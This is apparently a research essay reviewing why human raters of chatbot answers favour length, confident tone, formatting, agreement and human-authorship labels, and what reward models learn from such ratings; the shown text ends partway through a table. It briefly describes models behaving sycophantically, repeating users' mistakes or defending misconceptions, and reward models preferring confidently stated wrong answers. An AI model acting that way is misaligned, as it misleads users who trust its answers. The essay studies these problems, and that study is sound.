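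Many raters therefore seem to treat length as a sign of accuracy, including raters who are fairly good at spotting errors. This result favours transference but doesn't prove it, because there are two other possible explanations. Some raters may have taken "accuracy" to include completeness, and a longer correct answer contains more true statements. Raters also judged all three qualities of the same pair, so finding the long answer more helpful could have affected how accurate they thought it was.

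The experts may also have done better than the crowd because they spent longer, about two minutes on each pair, and not because they knew more. Each version appeared in as few as 28 of the experts' comparisons, so individual Elo gaps are imprecise. In Graeber and colleagues' model, people lean on categories when a judgement is hard. The crowd's results don't fit that well, because the questions were easy. Anyone who read the advice to drink ten cups of coffee, for example, could have seen the problem. Low involvement is a more likely explanation, and perhaps the raters skimmed the answers.

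(Wu and Aji's paper also reports votes by GPT-4, which favoured longer answers even more strongly than people did. Those votes are evidence about automated judges, not about human raters.)

Length can mislead raters about accuracy. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) shows that a smaller share of a model's claims are true when its answers are longer, mainly because the model runs out of facts it has learned and adds speculative details. Raters are therefore mistaken if they assume that a thorough answer is more reliable sentence by sentence. A long answer may still contain more true statements in total, so a reader who wants coverage can reasonably prefer it.

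Not all human studies show that people trust longer answers. In Hosking and colleagues' study, overall scores rose with length only until repetition became a problem, and raters marked more factual errors in short and long answers than in medium-length ones. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), participants had to accept correct model answers and reject wrong ones. They were right more often about medium-length answers than short ones, and long answers brought no comparable benefit. That experiment measured how well people detect errors, not whether they like or trust longer answers. Its results suggest that a moderate amount of explanation gives people something to check, and that adding more doesn't help much.

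### Hedges

The clearest evidence that people infer accuracy from tone comes from an experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), which asked 25 people about the capitals of obscure countries. Participants saw only the opening of an imaginary AI agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the agent or look up the answer later. They relied on the agent nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when it was hedged. They relied on a plain opening, such as "The answer is", almost as often as on an expression of certainty.

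Participants had no content to like here, so they must have been judging reliability. When Zhou and colleagues tested nine models from 2023 on multiple-choice questions, answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time and hedged ones 32%, so tone was some guide to accuracy. If relying on a wrong answer loses as much as relying on a right one gains, and looking it up neither gains nor loses anything, a rational person would rely on any answer with more than a 50% chance of being right. With those figures, they would accept every confident answer and look up every hedged one. The large swing in participants' choices therefore doesn't show that they overestimated how closely confidence tracks accuracy.

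Similar caution applies to the experiment's later stages, where participants earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and learned each time whether Marvin had been right. In one version, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Participants relied on about 73% of the confident wrong answers, which Zhou and colleagues describe as overreliance. But 66% of Marvin's confident answers in those rounds were right, so relying on every confident answer would have earned an average of about a third of a point per answer, while looking the answers up earned nothing.

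Feedback did change how participants used tone. When Marvin's confidence always matched his accuracy, reliance on his confident answers rose from 94% in the early rounds to 99% after 20 rounds, and reliance on hedged ones fell from 7% to about 1%. Participants who had seen the five confident errors made the right choice only 86% of the time once Marvin had become reliable, while another group, who had seen five hedged answers turn out to be right, recovered to 98%. People can evidently learn how well a particular model's tone indicates its accuracy, though they learn more slowly after being misled by confidence. Raters don't usually find out which answer was right, so they have less chance to learn this.

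Zhou and colleagues also looked for hedges and expressions of certainty in four preference datasets used to train an open reward model. Unlike in the experiment, raters didn't favour expressions of certainty, which appeared in 2.72% of chosen answers and 2.95% of rejected ones. Raters also seemed to dislike doubt, as hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen answers and 5.02% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain answers 9% more often than emphatic ones, and hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones.

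These datasets show which answers were preferred, but not why. Models hedged more when they were wrong, so raters may have rejected hedged answers because they were worse. One of the four datasets is called "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise", so people may not have made all of the choices. Still, the pattern suggests that the confident ibuprofen answer would gain most of its advantage from containing no hedges, and wouldn't need to include claims of certainty. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that reward models similarly prefer wrong answers stated directly to wrong answers that express uncertainty.

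Tone is also easier to judge than accuracy. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends this research beyond English. Its raters, carefully selected native-level or highly proficient speakers, judged how certain model answers sounded and matched the agreed label between 79% and 93% of the time. Hosking and colleagues' raters agreed less about facts than about an obvious fault such as refusal. The two studies' measures aren't directly comparable, but a hurried rater can recognise an uncertain tone more quickly than a false claim about lithium.

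### Formatting

There is plenty of evidence that people choose formatted answers, but very little about what they infer from the formatting. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, analysed 49,865 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put their own questions to two models and vote for the better answer. Winning answers averaged 192 words and losing answers 160. Bold text appeared in 7.6% of winners and 4.5% of losers, and lists appeared in 38.8% of winners and 31.7% of losers. Winners were also a little more likely to contain exclamation marks or open with an affirmative word such as "Sure". The differences for emojis and links were tiny, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that people don't share GPT-4's preference for them.

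These results don't show that formatting caused the votes. A stronger model might both use more lists and give better answers, and long answers have more room for lists. Even if formatting was the cause, voters might prefer a list because it is easier to follow rather than because it seems more accurate. A more revealing test compares two answers that differ only in formatting. Zhang and colleagues ran this test on GPT-4 and on reward models, but not on people.

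Asking people why one answer beat another doesn't settle whether tone, length or formatting made it seem more accurate. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) proposes that 21 preferences can explain most choices in Chatbot Arena. In its study, 50 people saw pairs of answers, were told which had won and gave reasons why. The list covered all but the 8.35% of replies that were "other reasons". But these people were explaining someone else's choice. If a voter had chosen an answer because its headings made it look authoritative, another person could easily have credited the choice to the answer's accuracy.

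*Judging the Judges* (2026) examined whether automated judges' preference for markdown, the code that produces headings, bold text and bullet points, reflected a real advantage for readers. Two people, one of them the first author, looked at 30 pairs of answers with the formatting displayed and chose the one they would rather read and use. They chose the markdown answer 57% of the time, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. This is weak evidence either way, because it is compatible with both no preference and a 70% preference for markdown. They weren't asked which answer they thought was more accurate, so the result doesn't show whether formatting affected that judgement.

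Readers can prefer one piece of work to another without agreeing with it more. The best example comes from a study that wasn't about chatbot answers. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) compared a person's and an AI's attempts to find ableist language in a text, explain the problem and suggest a correction. Readers who went through the work sentence by sentence agreed with both to a similarly high degree. When asked which they preferred overall, 43.9% chose the AI's work, 23.4% chose the person's, and the rest had no preference. The authors suggest that the AI's work may have seemed more coherent, better formatted or easier to interpret as a whole.

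If that is the reason, readers preferred the AI's work for its style even though the style didn't make any individual judgement seem more correct, which is the opposite of what transference predicts. But the researchers didn't vary style separately, so something else about the AI's work could explain the preference. Readers rated its corrections slightly higher in six of seven comparisons, and may have cared about corrections most. The procedure may also have mattered, because these readers had to judge the content one sentence at a time before giving an overall preference, which raters comparing two chatbot answers usually don't do.

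## How framing changes the standard a rater applies

Unlike transference, framing as Mullainathan and colleagues use the word changes the category itself, so the same cue can count for or against an answer. For example, a programmer asks how to undo their last change in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, and the model replies with only a command. A rater who reads the reply as a note from an expert colleague may admire its brevity, while one who reads it as a reply from customer support may think it lazy.

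As a made-up example, suppose that short notes from colleagues are good 80% of the time and long ones 60%, while short replies from customer support are good 30% of the time and long ones 70%. If w is 0.5 and two answers have equally good content, the short one scores 0.10 higher than the long one in the first category and 0.20 lower in the second. The gap changes because framing changes how much the rater values shortness. A rater who simply liked expert colleagues would raise both scores by the same amount, leaving the gap unchanged.

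An experimenter therefore has to vary both the supposed frame and some other feature of the answer, and see whether the frame changes the effect of that feature. Pairwise comparisons make this easier because general liking cancels out if the frame applies equally to both answers. The frame might still make raters more careless, but that would only pull their choices towards 50%. If it reverses which answer most raters choose, they must be reading the answers differently.

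### Agreement and marks of authority

Features of an answer can frame how a rater judges it. References may make it look like scholarship, and agreeing with the user may make it look like sensible advice. A rater might then read the same hedge as careful in one answer and evasive in another.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset. (Sycophancy here means seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, such as repeating a user's mistake.) They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, including which was more truthful, which was better supported by references and which better matched the user's beliefs. They used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed the probability that raters chose an answer, with the other features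 held constant.

No feature changed the probability that a rater would prefer a response by more than about six percentage points. An increase from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.24 when β is 1. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of raters' choices, though raters also favoured truthful answers. In some versions of the analysis, authoritativeness was a stronger predictor than matching the user's beliefs.

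This is reasonable evidence that raters reward agreement and an air of authority, but it can't show that framing changes the standard they apply. The regression adds up a fixed value for each feature, so truthfulness adds the same amount whether or not an answer agrees with the user. Detecting framing would take an extra term for the combination of truthfulness and agreement. A more direct experiment for references would add the same irrelevant citation to a careful answer and a careless one. Both ratings should rise equally if raters merely like citations, but the careless answer's rating should rise more if the citation makes raters more forgiving of carelessness.

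Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment with 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that diamonds form from coal. For each one, a model wrote a paragraph correcting the user and a persuasive paragraph defending the mistake. The researchers used a reward model to choose the most convincing defence from 4,096 attempts. Five crowd raters judged each pair without looking anything up, giving 1,330 comparisons. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

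These raters weren't the imaginary users who held the mistaken beliefs, so the result is weak evidence about whether people like being agreed with. It mostly shows that raters who don't know the subject can prefer a well-argued falsehood to a correction. The experiment also didn't compare the same arguments with and without agreement, so it can't show whether agreement changed how raters read them.

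Later work suggests that the preference for agreement is smaller and less uniform. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) scored how far answers in three preference datasets endorsed the user's claims. They also judged whether each claim was valid, since agreeing with a correct claim is usually right. The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

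| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers being compared most often agreed with the user to the same degree. When the user's moral claim was invalid rather than merely contested, raters' preference for agreement shrank sharply in HH-RLHF, turned slightly negative in Community Alignment, and grew slightly in Chatbot Arena.

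Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the three rating procedures put people in different roles. Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own questions, so a reply that agrees with a bad moral claim is often agreeing with the voter. HH-RLHF's raters only imagined they had written the request. Community Alignment's raters came from five countries and compared four answers at a time for a project on diverse values, which may have encouraged them to consider whether agreement was appropriate.

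If the role explains the pattern, this is closer to framing than anything in the 2023 regression, because raters value the same feature differently depending on what they think they are doing. But the datasets also differ in their raters, their prompts and the models that wrote the answers, and any of these differences could explain the pattern. Another limitation is that a language model graded the answers. When judging whether an answer agreed inappropriately, it matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 examples, which is good but leaves room for error in the smaller groups of claims.

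### Labels that name a person or an AI

A label is easier to control than an answer's tone because an experimenter can change it without changing the text. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) showed crowd raters pairs of texts, one written by a person and the other by a language model. The tasks were making an encyclopaedia paragraph more readable, summarising a news article and arguing for a position. Some raters saw no labels, some saw correct labels and some saw swapped labels. Together they made 16,200 judgements.

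Haverals and Martin (2025) ran a similar experiment with literature in *The human-authorship halo*. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one incident on a bus in many styles, and had GPT-4 write another version of each. Then 556 people chose which version better matched the intended style. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to Queneau's version.

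| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing (Zhu and colleagues) | 48.8 | 64.8 | 31.6 |
| Summarising (Zhu and colleagues) | 45.0 | 60.8 | 23.5 |
| Persuading (Zhu and colleagues) | 48.9 | 63.7 | 31.6 |
| Matching a style (Haverals and Martin) | 44.7 | 52.2 | 38.5 |

People favoured whichever text was labelled as human-written. Swapping the labels moved choices by 32 to 37 percentage points in Zhu and colleagues' tasks and by 13.7 in Haverals and Martin's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these shifts mean that of two equally good texts, the one labelled as human-written would win about two thirds of the time in the first study and 57% of the time in the second. Without labels, raters in Zhu and colleagues' study could barely tell which texts people had written, so their preference must have come mostly from the labels.

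Neither result shows that the label changed the raters' standard. One text in each pair was labelled human and the other AI, so a general dislike of AI writing would produce the same numbers. Zhu and colleagues' results slightly favour that explanation. The label had a similar effect in all three of their tasks, although one asked about readability, another about relevance and clarity, and the third about support for an argument. If the label mainly changed how people read particular features, its effect would probably vary more with the question.

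Haverals and Martin's study comes closer to testing whether framing changes the standard, because it lets us compare the label's effect across styles. In one exercise, a lipogram, the writer must avoid the letter "e". Queneau's translator managed this, but GPT-4 used the letter nine times. When the labels were correct, 12 of 31 people chose GPT-4's version, but only 6 of 33 did when it was labelled as Queneau's. The human label seems to have made people less likely to choose it.

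Haverals and Martin take this to mean that people stuck to the rule whatever the label. But that would remove the label's effect, not reverse it. Perhaps people expected more of Queneau and held the nine mistakes against him, which would be a real framing effect. The fall may also be due to chance, because the evidence for it is borderline with so few people and it comes from just one of 30 styles.

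The clearest signs of a changed standard in this study come from AI judges, which had to explain their choices. Claude Sonnet 4 praised the invented vocabulary in Queneau's science-fiction passage under the correct labels, then dismissed the same words as excessive when the labels were swapped. Across 5,846 pairs of explanations from 14 models, arguments about word choice or rule-following switched sides about 30% of the time, compared with 9% for arguments about clarity. But the models also changed which text they chose in 32.5% of pairs, so some may have made a different choice first and then found reasons for it. The human participants gave no explanations to compare.

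Labels don't always change ratings. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave each reader one of two very short stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The story was labelled as written by a person, labelled as written by an AI, or given no author label. Among the 254 readers analysed, the average rating was 4.72 out of 7 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The study could have missed a modest penalty, since the results are compatible with anything from no penalty to one of about 0.6 points.

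Readers noticed the label, typically guessing that the "human" story took 148 minutes to write and the "AI" story six. Those who imagined more effort also enjoyed the story more, but this link was about equally strong under all three labels, with correlations of 0.37 for AI, 0.33 for human and 0.33 for no author. So the label changed how much effort readers inferred but didn't clearly change how much that effort mattered to them. The label's effect also didn't differ reliably between the two stories. Both comparisons are suitable tests of framing, but with roughly 80 readers per label they would only detect a large effect.

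The studies' results may differ partly because Todasco and Cesare's readers had nothing to compare the story with. An experiment in *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing* (2024) is consistent with this explanation. When assessors learned who had written each synopsis, the AI's lead in overall score fell from 0.257 to 0.107. Its synopses lost marks for readability, understandability and attractiveness, while the human scores hardly changed. When assessors believed that an AI had written every synopsis, both human and AI synopses lost marks for readability and understandability.

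Separate marks for each criterion are more informative than one overall choice, but a poor first impression could affect all of them, as Hosking and colleagues suspected with their own raters. To show that framing changes the standard raters apply, an experimenter would have to find, for example, that long sentences lower a text's readability mark more when it is labelled "AI" than when it is labelled "human".

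Raters who produce preference data usually know that a model wrote both answers, so a preference for human work can't favour either one. A shared label could still matter if it changed which category raters used. Telling raters that both answers came from a medical specialist, for example, might make a short answer look expert instead of lazy. None of these four studies asked people to choose between two texts with the same label, the comparison that would matter most for preference data.

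### The question, the examples and the order

The question put to a rater applies to both answers, so changing its wording is a good way to test for framing. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) did this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using two theories of how people compare stretches of an agent's behaviour. One is that people add up the rewards the agent earned, and the other is that they consider how far it fell short of the best it could have done. A delivery driver who starts miles away and makes no mistakes does badly by the first standard and perfectly by the second.

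One group of participants got a question that encouraged the first standard, another got one that encouraged the second, and a control group got a neutral one. Their training was otherwise the same. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, cites this work as evidence that simple changes in wording or display shift people's preferences. Because all the groups judged the same options, the design can show a changed standard. But judging an agent's behaviour is not much like judging a page of medical advice, so the size of the effect may not carry over to medical advice.

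Raters can interpret even the same wording differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. The one-line Git command is very actionable but not very informative, so two raters could agree about what it contains and still disagree about whether it is helpful. Asking them again wouldn't reveal the problem, because each would give the same answer. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking how raters interpret the criteria and varying the wording to see whether their ratings stay the same.

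They also analysed two existing datasets of human ratings and found that removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A change this large suggests that unstable ratings don't just cancel out. It doesn't show that wording caused the instability, though, because the inconsistent raters may have been careless or had no real opinion.

Examples in the instructions could affect raters much as wording does. If the guidelines show a two-sentence answer marked as unhelpful, raters may learn to see short answers as lazy. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) cites research by Parmar and colleagues on "instruction bias", in which a dataset creator's instructions influence the workers and can make a model look better than it is. To test framing, researchers could give two groups of raters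 different examples but the same pairs of answers, then compare how much length mattered to each group. Hosking and colleagues did something fairly close when they primed raters with a list of errors, which made errors count for more in the raters' overall scores.

The order of the answers can affect ratings without any framing. Wu describes an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Because the pairs were identical, position couldn't have worked by changing how people interpreted a difference between them.

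Developers can deal with position bias by randomising the order of the answers, but this makes the fitted gap between them too small. Suppose one answer is a point better than the other, β is 1 and being on the right is also worth a point. The better answer wins 88% of comparisons when it is on the right and 50% when it is on the left, or 69% on average. The fitted gap is then 0.80 instead of 1, though it still has the right sign.

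Randomising the order of the answers does less to correct for framing than for raters favouring one side. Reading a long, thorough answer first might set a standard that makes a short one look lazy, while reading the short one first might make the long one look padded. To detect this, the experimenter would have to check whether the effect of length depends on the order, as well as whether raters favour one side.

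Asking raters to explain their choices won't reliably reveal which standard they used. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and then justify some of their choices. In 200 cases, the heading "You selected this response as the better one" appeared above the answer they had rejected. They didn't object in 91% of those cases. One participant had chosen a reasonable account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate" even though it called Lucifer a planet.

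The heading may have acted as a frame by making participants look for strengths in a text they had just rejected. But they had already chosen, so the experiment doesn't show that a frame would have changed their choice. Some participants may also have noticed the switch and decided not to argue, as 40% showed some sign of awareness and some justifications fitted the original choice.

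## Other explanations for the same ratings

A rater who chooses the confident, wrong answer about ibuprofen and lithium may have a reason other than coarse thinking. They may have decided that checking wasn't worth the time, or known too little pharmacology to check. They may have had no real view and picked an answer because the task required one, or they may just like clear, confident prose. The preference data look the same in every case, but the explanation matters because a longer deadline would help a rater who was short of time and not one who likes confident prose.

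### The cost of checking

Suppose one of two answers is right, and the confident one is right 70% of the time. Looking up the facts takes five minutes, worth about $1.17 to a rater who could otherwise earn $14 an hour. Checking improves the rater's choice only in the 30% of cases where the confident answer is wrong, so it is worthwhile only if the rater values a correct choice at more than $1.17 / 0.3, or about $3.90. If raters earn the same whichever answer they choose and never learn which was right, they have little reason to check.

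This rater uses tone because it takes little effort to judge and is a fairly good guide, and would stop if it became a bad one. A coarse thinker would keep using it even then, because their trust in tone comes from listening to human experts.

Some evidence suggests that raters work under this kind of pressure. Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, described raters who could earn as little as $14 an hour. Documents that Bloomberg saw set deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. Raters were supposed to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search, under guidelines that read, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check".

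Raters who work slowly may also lose future work as well as time. In a press release from the Alphabet Workers Union, a Google rater says that an automated system can lock people out for taking too long, leaving them without paid work for days or weeks. Handing back too many tasks can have the same result. At $14 an hour, a 1% chance of losing a 40-hour week would add an expected loss of $5.60 to a slow check. Alba reports that Google disputed that it automatically flagged raters for exceeding time targets and said its contractor Appen handled performance reviews.

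Eight members of Congress raised the issue with nine AI companies in a letter from Senator Markey's office (2023). They wrote that workers "may have little time to assess an answer's safety" and asked whether the companies made sure workers had enough time to do each task accurately. Their source for the claim about time was a post by the same union, so the letter isn't independent confirmation. All this evidence concerns conditions in 2023. It suggests that some raters had very little time, but not that the lack of time made them favour confident answers.

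The effort of checking answers may also cause coarse thinking, rather than being an alternative to it. In a study by Graeber and colleagues, investors relied more on categories when they had more text to read and less time to read it. To distinguish the two explanations, we need to know whether raters who don't check an answer trust its tone as much as is warranted for this model or as much as would be warranted for a person.

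### Subjects the rater doesn't know

More time won't help much if a rater doesn't know what to look for. According to Alba, the Google contractors had no specific expertise in the subjects they judged, which ranged from medication doses to state laws. One example in their instructions was about evidence for the right dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. A rater might confirm the usual dose with a quick search, but would need some training to notice that an answer had left out a dangerous interaction.

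A rater who can't judge an answer's content can still use its tone sensibly, giving tone only as much weight as its link to accuracy in this model's answers justifies. If lack of knowledge explains the ratings, raters should modestly prefer confident answers on unfamiliar subjects, but not in their own field. The preference should also disappear if raters learn that tone is no guide to accuracy, leaving them to guess.

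Lack of knowledge would explain why raters in Sharma and colleagues' experiment with common misconceptions did worse when the falsehood was harder to recognise. It is a weaker explanation for why crowd raters favoured long, absurd answers to Wu and Aji's easy questions, or why Hosking and colleagues' raters missed repetition.

Knowledge also makes checking faster. A pharmacist might need ten seconds to see what is wrong with the confident ibuprofen answer, while someone else might need half an hour. If pharmacists do better, that alone doesn't show whether other raters were unable to check or just unwilling to spend the time.

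### No settled view

A rater with plenty of time and knowledge may still have no opinion to report. Survey researchers have found since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no real view, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters do this too, and place ratings on a range. Non-attitudes, at one end, are responses with no preference behind them. Constructed preferences are ones people form on the spot from whatever stands out, so they can change when something else does. Genuine preferences, at the other end, tend to stay the same over time and across wordings. Raters may also misread or misunderstand the task, and Ghafouri and colleagues call the effect on ratings a measurement artefact.

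Non-attitudes alone can't explain why a wrong answer wins most comparisons. If 40% of raters choose at random and the rest choose the right answer 73% of the time, the right answer still wins about 64% of comparisons. Random choices shrink the fitted reward gap from 1 point to 0.57 but can't make it negative. Constructed preferences can make the wrong answer win, because a confident tone or a neat list may stand out more than a mistake about lithium.

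Ghafouri and colleagues studied how stable ratings are in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies. They looked at 683 pairs of very similar exchanges, where the same person had scored both exchanges in a pair. In about 20% of the pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They then examined 44 of these inconsistent cases in which the exchanges were identical, and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the same routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, a reply that a reader could find either balanced or evasive.

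Ghafouri and colleagues classified only cases that were already inconsistent, so the 25 non-attitudes don't mean that most ratings are empty. Their classification is also somewhat circular, because they separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences partly by whether the content gives anyone a reason to have a preference. An inconsistent rating of a greeting therefore almost has to be a non-attitude.

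The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is. When two prompts meant the same thing but used different wording, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another. This part of the analysis used only three pairs of equivalent prompts, so the percentage might be quite different for other pairs.

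The less consistent raters also tended to see less harm. The more consistent half rated 13.19 points higher on average, which helps to explain why removing the least consistent raters reversed 18.6% of the majority verdicts. In their abstract, Ghafouri and colleagues describe a shift of over 13 points as the effect of this filtering, but in their analysis, 13.19 is the difference between the two halves. If both halves gave the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the average by only about 6.6 points.

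Part of this pattern may have a simpler explanation. Someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 will look consistent because their scores have little room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear cases. That makes carelessness a less likely explanation, though a person can pass an attention check and still give little thought to the next item.

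These datasets don't show how unstable judgements of accuracy are, because whether a reply about a celebrity is balanced is partly a matter of opinion, unlike a factual question such as whether ibuprofen is safe with lithium. Coarse thinking would usually produce stable ratings, since an answer's tone doesn't change between readings.

Wu's experiment tests people's memory of their choices rather than their judgement of accuracy, so it doesn't show that raters have no settled views. When participants explained their choices, they saw only one answer, with nothing to show whether it had been A or B. They failed to object to 91% of swapped choices, and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none of their four swaps.

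The explanations also suggest that some of the original preferences survived. In 34.5% of swaps, people gave reasons that fitted the answer they had actually chosen, and in 21% their reasons came from the substituted answer. Most of the other explanations were too vague to trace to either answer. Language models did much of the sorting, so these percentages are approximate.

Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on 56.1% of pairs, slightly more than the 50% expected from guessing. Weak but real preferences can produce this figure. If each person independently chooses the better answer 67.5% of the time, two people will agree on 0.675² + 0.325², or about 56.1%, of pairs. A mixture of firm views and guesses can also produce it, and researchers would have to show the same people the same pairs again to tell which explanation is right.

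### When style is worth having

A rater may also choose the confident answer because they enjoy reading it, even if they suspect it is wrong. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the rater's job is to extend the designers' judgement, give evidence or exercise authority, the three roles that Coyne describes.

If raters are extending the designers' judgement, preferring confident prose is an error only when the designers don't share that preference. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model whose developers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences" and used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft cut-off when selecting raters. On this view, a developer can make ignoring small errors part of the rater's job. The Google guidelines that Alba described included an answer about Michael Jackson that dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. The guidelines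 called the mistake "minor in the context of answering the question", so a rater who overlooked it would be following instructions.

Google also said that some contractors worried about accuracy may have been rating tone and presentation instead. If so, some of the apparent bias towards style may be what the developer asked for.

Raters who are judging a factual claim shouldn't let their enjoyment of an answer affect the rating, because it has no bearing on whether, for example, two drugs interact. But if they are judging what users like, their own taste is the information the developer wants, provided they resemble the users. If raters have the authority to decide how a model should write, designers can't dismiss their choice of a confident style as a mistake just because they disagree with it.

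Coyne would treat the accuracy of a medication dose as a question of evidence, but would leave the choice between an excited and a neutral tone mainly to the designers, who have a legitimate interest in how their product sounds. But raters asked "Which answer is better?" have to judge both at once. Coyne similarly criticizes InstructGPT's instruction to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" because it didn't specify whose standard raters should use.

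We can't tell a taste for style from coarse thinking by raters' choices alone. A rater who knows which answer is right, but values confident prose at 0.15 and correctness at 0.50, would make all the same choices as a coarse thinker with a w of 0.5.

Taste is a less convincing explanation for the choices of a coarse thinker with a w of 0.8, who gives an answer more credit for confidence than for correctness. To make the same choices out of taste, a rater would have to care more about an answer's tone than about whether it could poison someone. Taste also doesn't explain why Hosking and colleagues' raters marked fewer factual errors in authoritative answers, unless liking an answer changed what they believed about its facts.

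### An experiment to separate the explanations

A suitable experiment could have pharmacists and tax accountants judge pairs of answers about both drugs and tax. Each person would be a specialist for half the pairs and a layperson for the rest. One answer in each pair would be right, and the researchers would write a confident and a hesitant version of each answer. Some raters would get one minute per pair and others ten. None could look anything up, since a layperson with ten minutes and a search engine might do as well as a specialist.

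For some raters, the confident answer would be right in 80% of pairs, and for others in 50%. Practice rounds with feedback would let them learn which. The researchers would also tell half of the second group outright that tone was no guide to accuracy. By swapping the tones within a pair, they could measure how much confidence helped an answer win. The explanations predict different changes in that advantage:

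| Explanation | More time | Rater's own field | Tone uninformative | Rater told so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking is costly | Shrinks | Shrinks | Disappears once learned | Disappears |
| Rater lacks knowledge | Changes little | Disappears | Disappears once learned | Disappears |
| No settled view | No stable pattern | No stable pattern | No stable pattern | No stable pattern |
| Taste for style | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
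| Coarse thinking | Shrinks if w depends on difficulty | Shrinks if w depends on difficulty | Shrinks partly | Remainder stays |

For example, a coarse thinker with a w of 0.5 might be unable to judge the content and expect confident people to be right 30 percentage points more often than hesitant ones. If confident answers are right 80% of the time and hesitant ones 20%, the true gap is 60 points, but this rater perceives 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 30 = 45 points. If tone carries no information, the rater still perceives a gap of 15 points. A rational rater would perceive a gap of 60 points in the first case and none in the second.

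The researchers should compare these advantages in reward points rather than percentages. With β at 1, a preference for confidence that adds half a point to an answer's reward raises its chance of winning from 50% to 62% if the two answers are otherwise equal, but only from 88% to 92% if it is already two points ahead. A specialist's preference for style could therefore look weaker in percentages just because the specialist can tell which answer is right.

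A rater who uses tone sensibly but also enjoys confident prose would give ratings much like a coarse thinker's, because confident answers would keep some of their advantage after the warning. To separate the two, the researchers could ask half the raters which answer they prefer and the other half which is more accurate, with a bonus for being right. Coarse thinking should still affect judgements of accuracy, but taste should not. Showing some pairs again a week later would help identify raters with no settled view.

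This design has 24 conditions. Detecting a drop from 60% to 50% in how often raters choose the confident answer would take nearly 400 independent choices per condition, or a little over 9,000 in total. The study would need more than that because one person's choices aren't independent. This is feasible, since Zhu and colleagues collected 16,200 judgements.

The effect of the warning could be hard to interpret. Raters might not believe the warning, or might overcorrect and start favouring hesitant answers. It could also make a coarse thinker stop treating the model as a human expert. The advantage of confident answers would then disappear even though coarse thinking had caused it. If raters still preferred confident answers despite both the warning and the bonus for accuracy, that would be much stronger evidence for coarse thinking than the loss of that preference would be against it.

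The 1994 study of down jackets is probably the closest existing test of such a warning. The warning failed there, and neither the effort of checking nor a lack of knowledge explains the failure very well, but some people may simply have liked the name "alpine class".

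## What a reward model learns from category-based ratings

Raters may favour a confident answer for any of these reasons, but the reward model receives only their choices. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a rater judges entirely by category, so that w is 1. Under the rater formula, they value every confident answer at 0.8 and every hesitant one at 0.5, whether right or wrong. If β is 4, the gap of 0.3 becomes 1.2 in the Bradley-Terry formula, and the rater chooses the confident answer in about 77% of the pairs that contain one of each. When both answers have the same form, the rater picks each half the time.

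| Answers compared | Rater chooses the first |
|---|---|
| Confident and right, hesitant and right | 77% |
| Confident and right, hesitant and wrong | 77% |
| Confident and wrong, hesitant and right | 77% |
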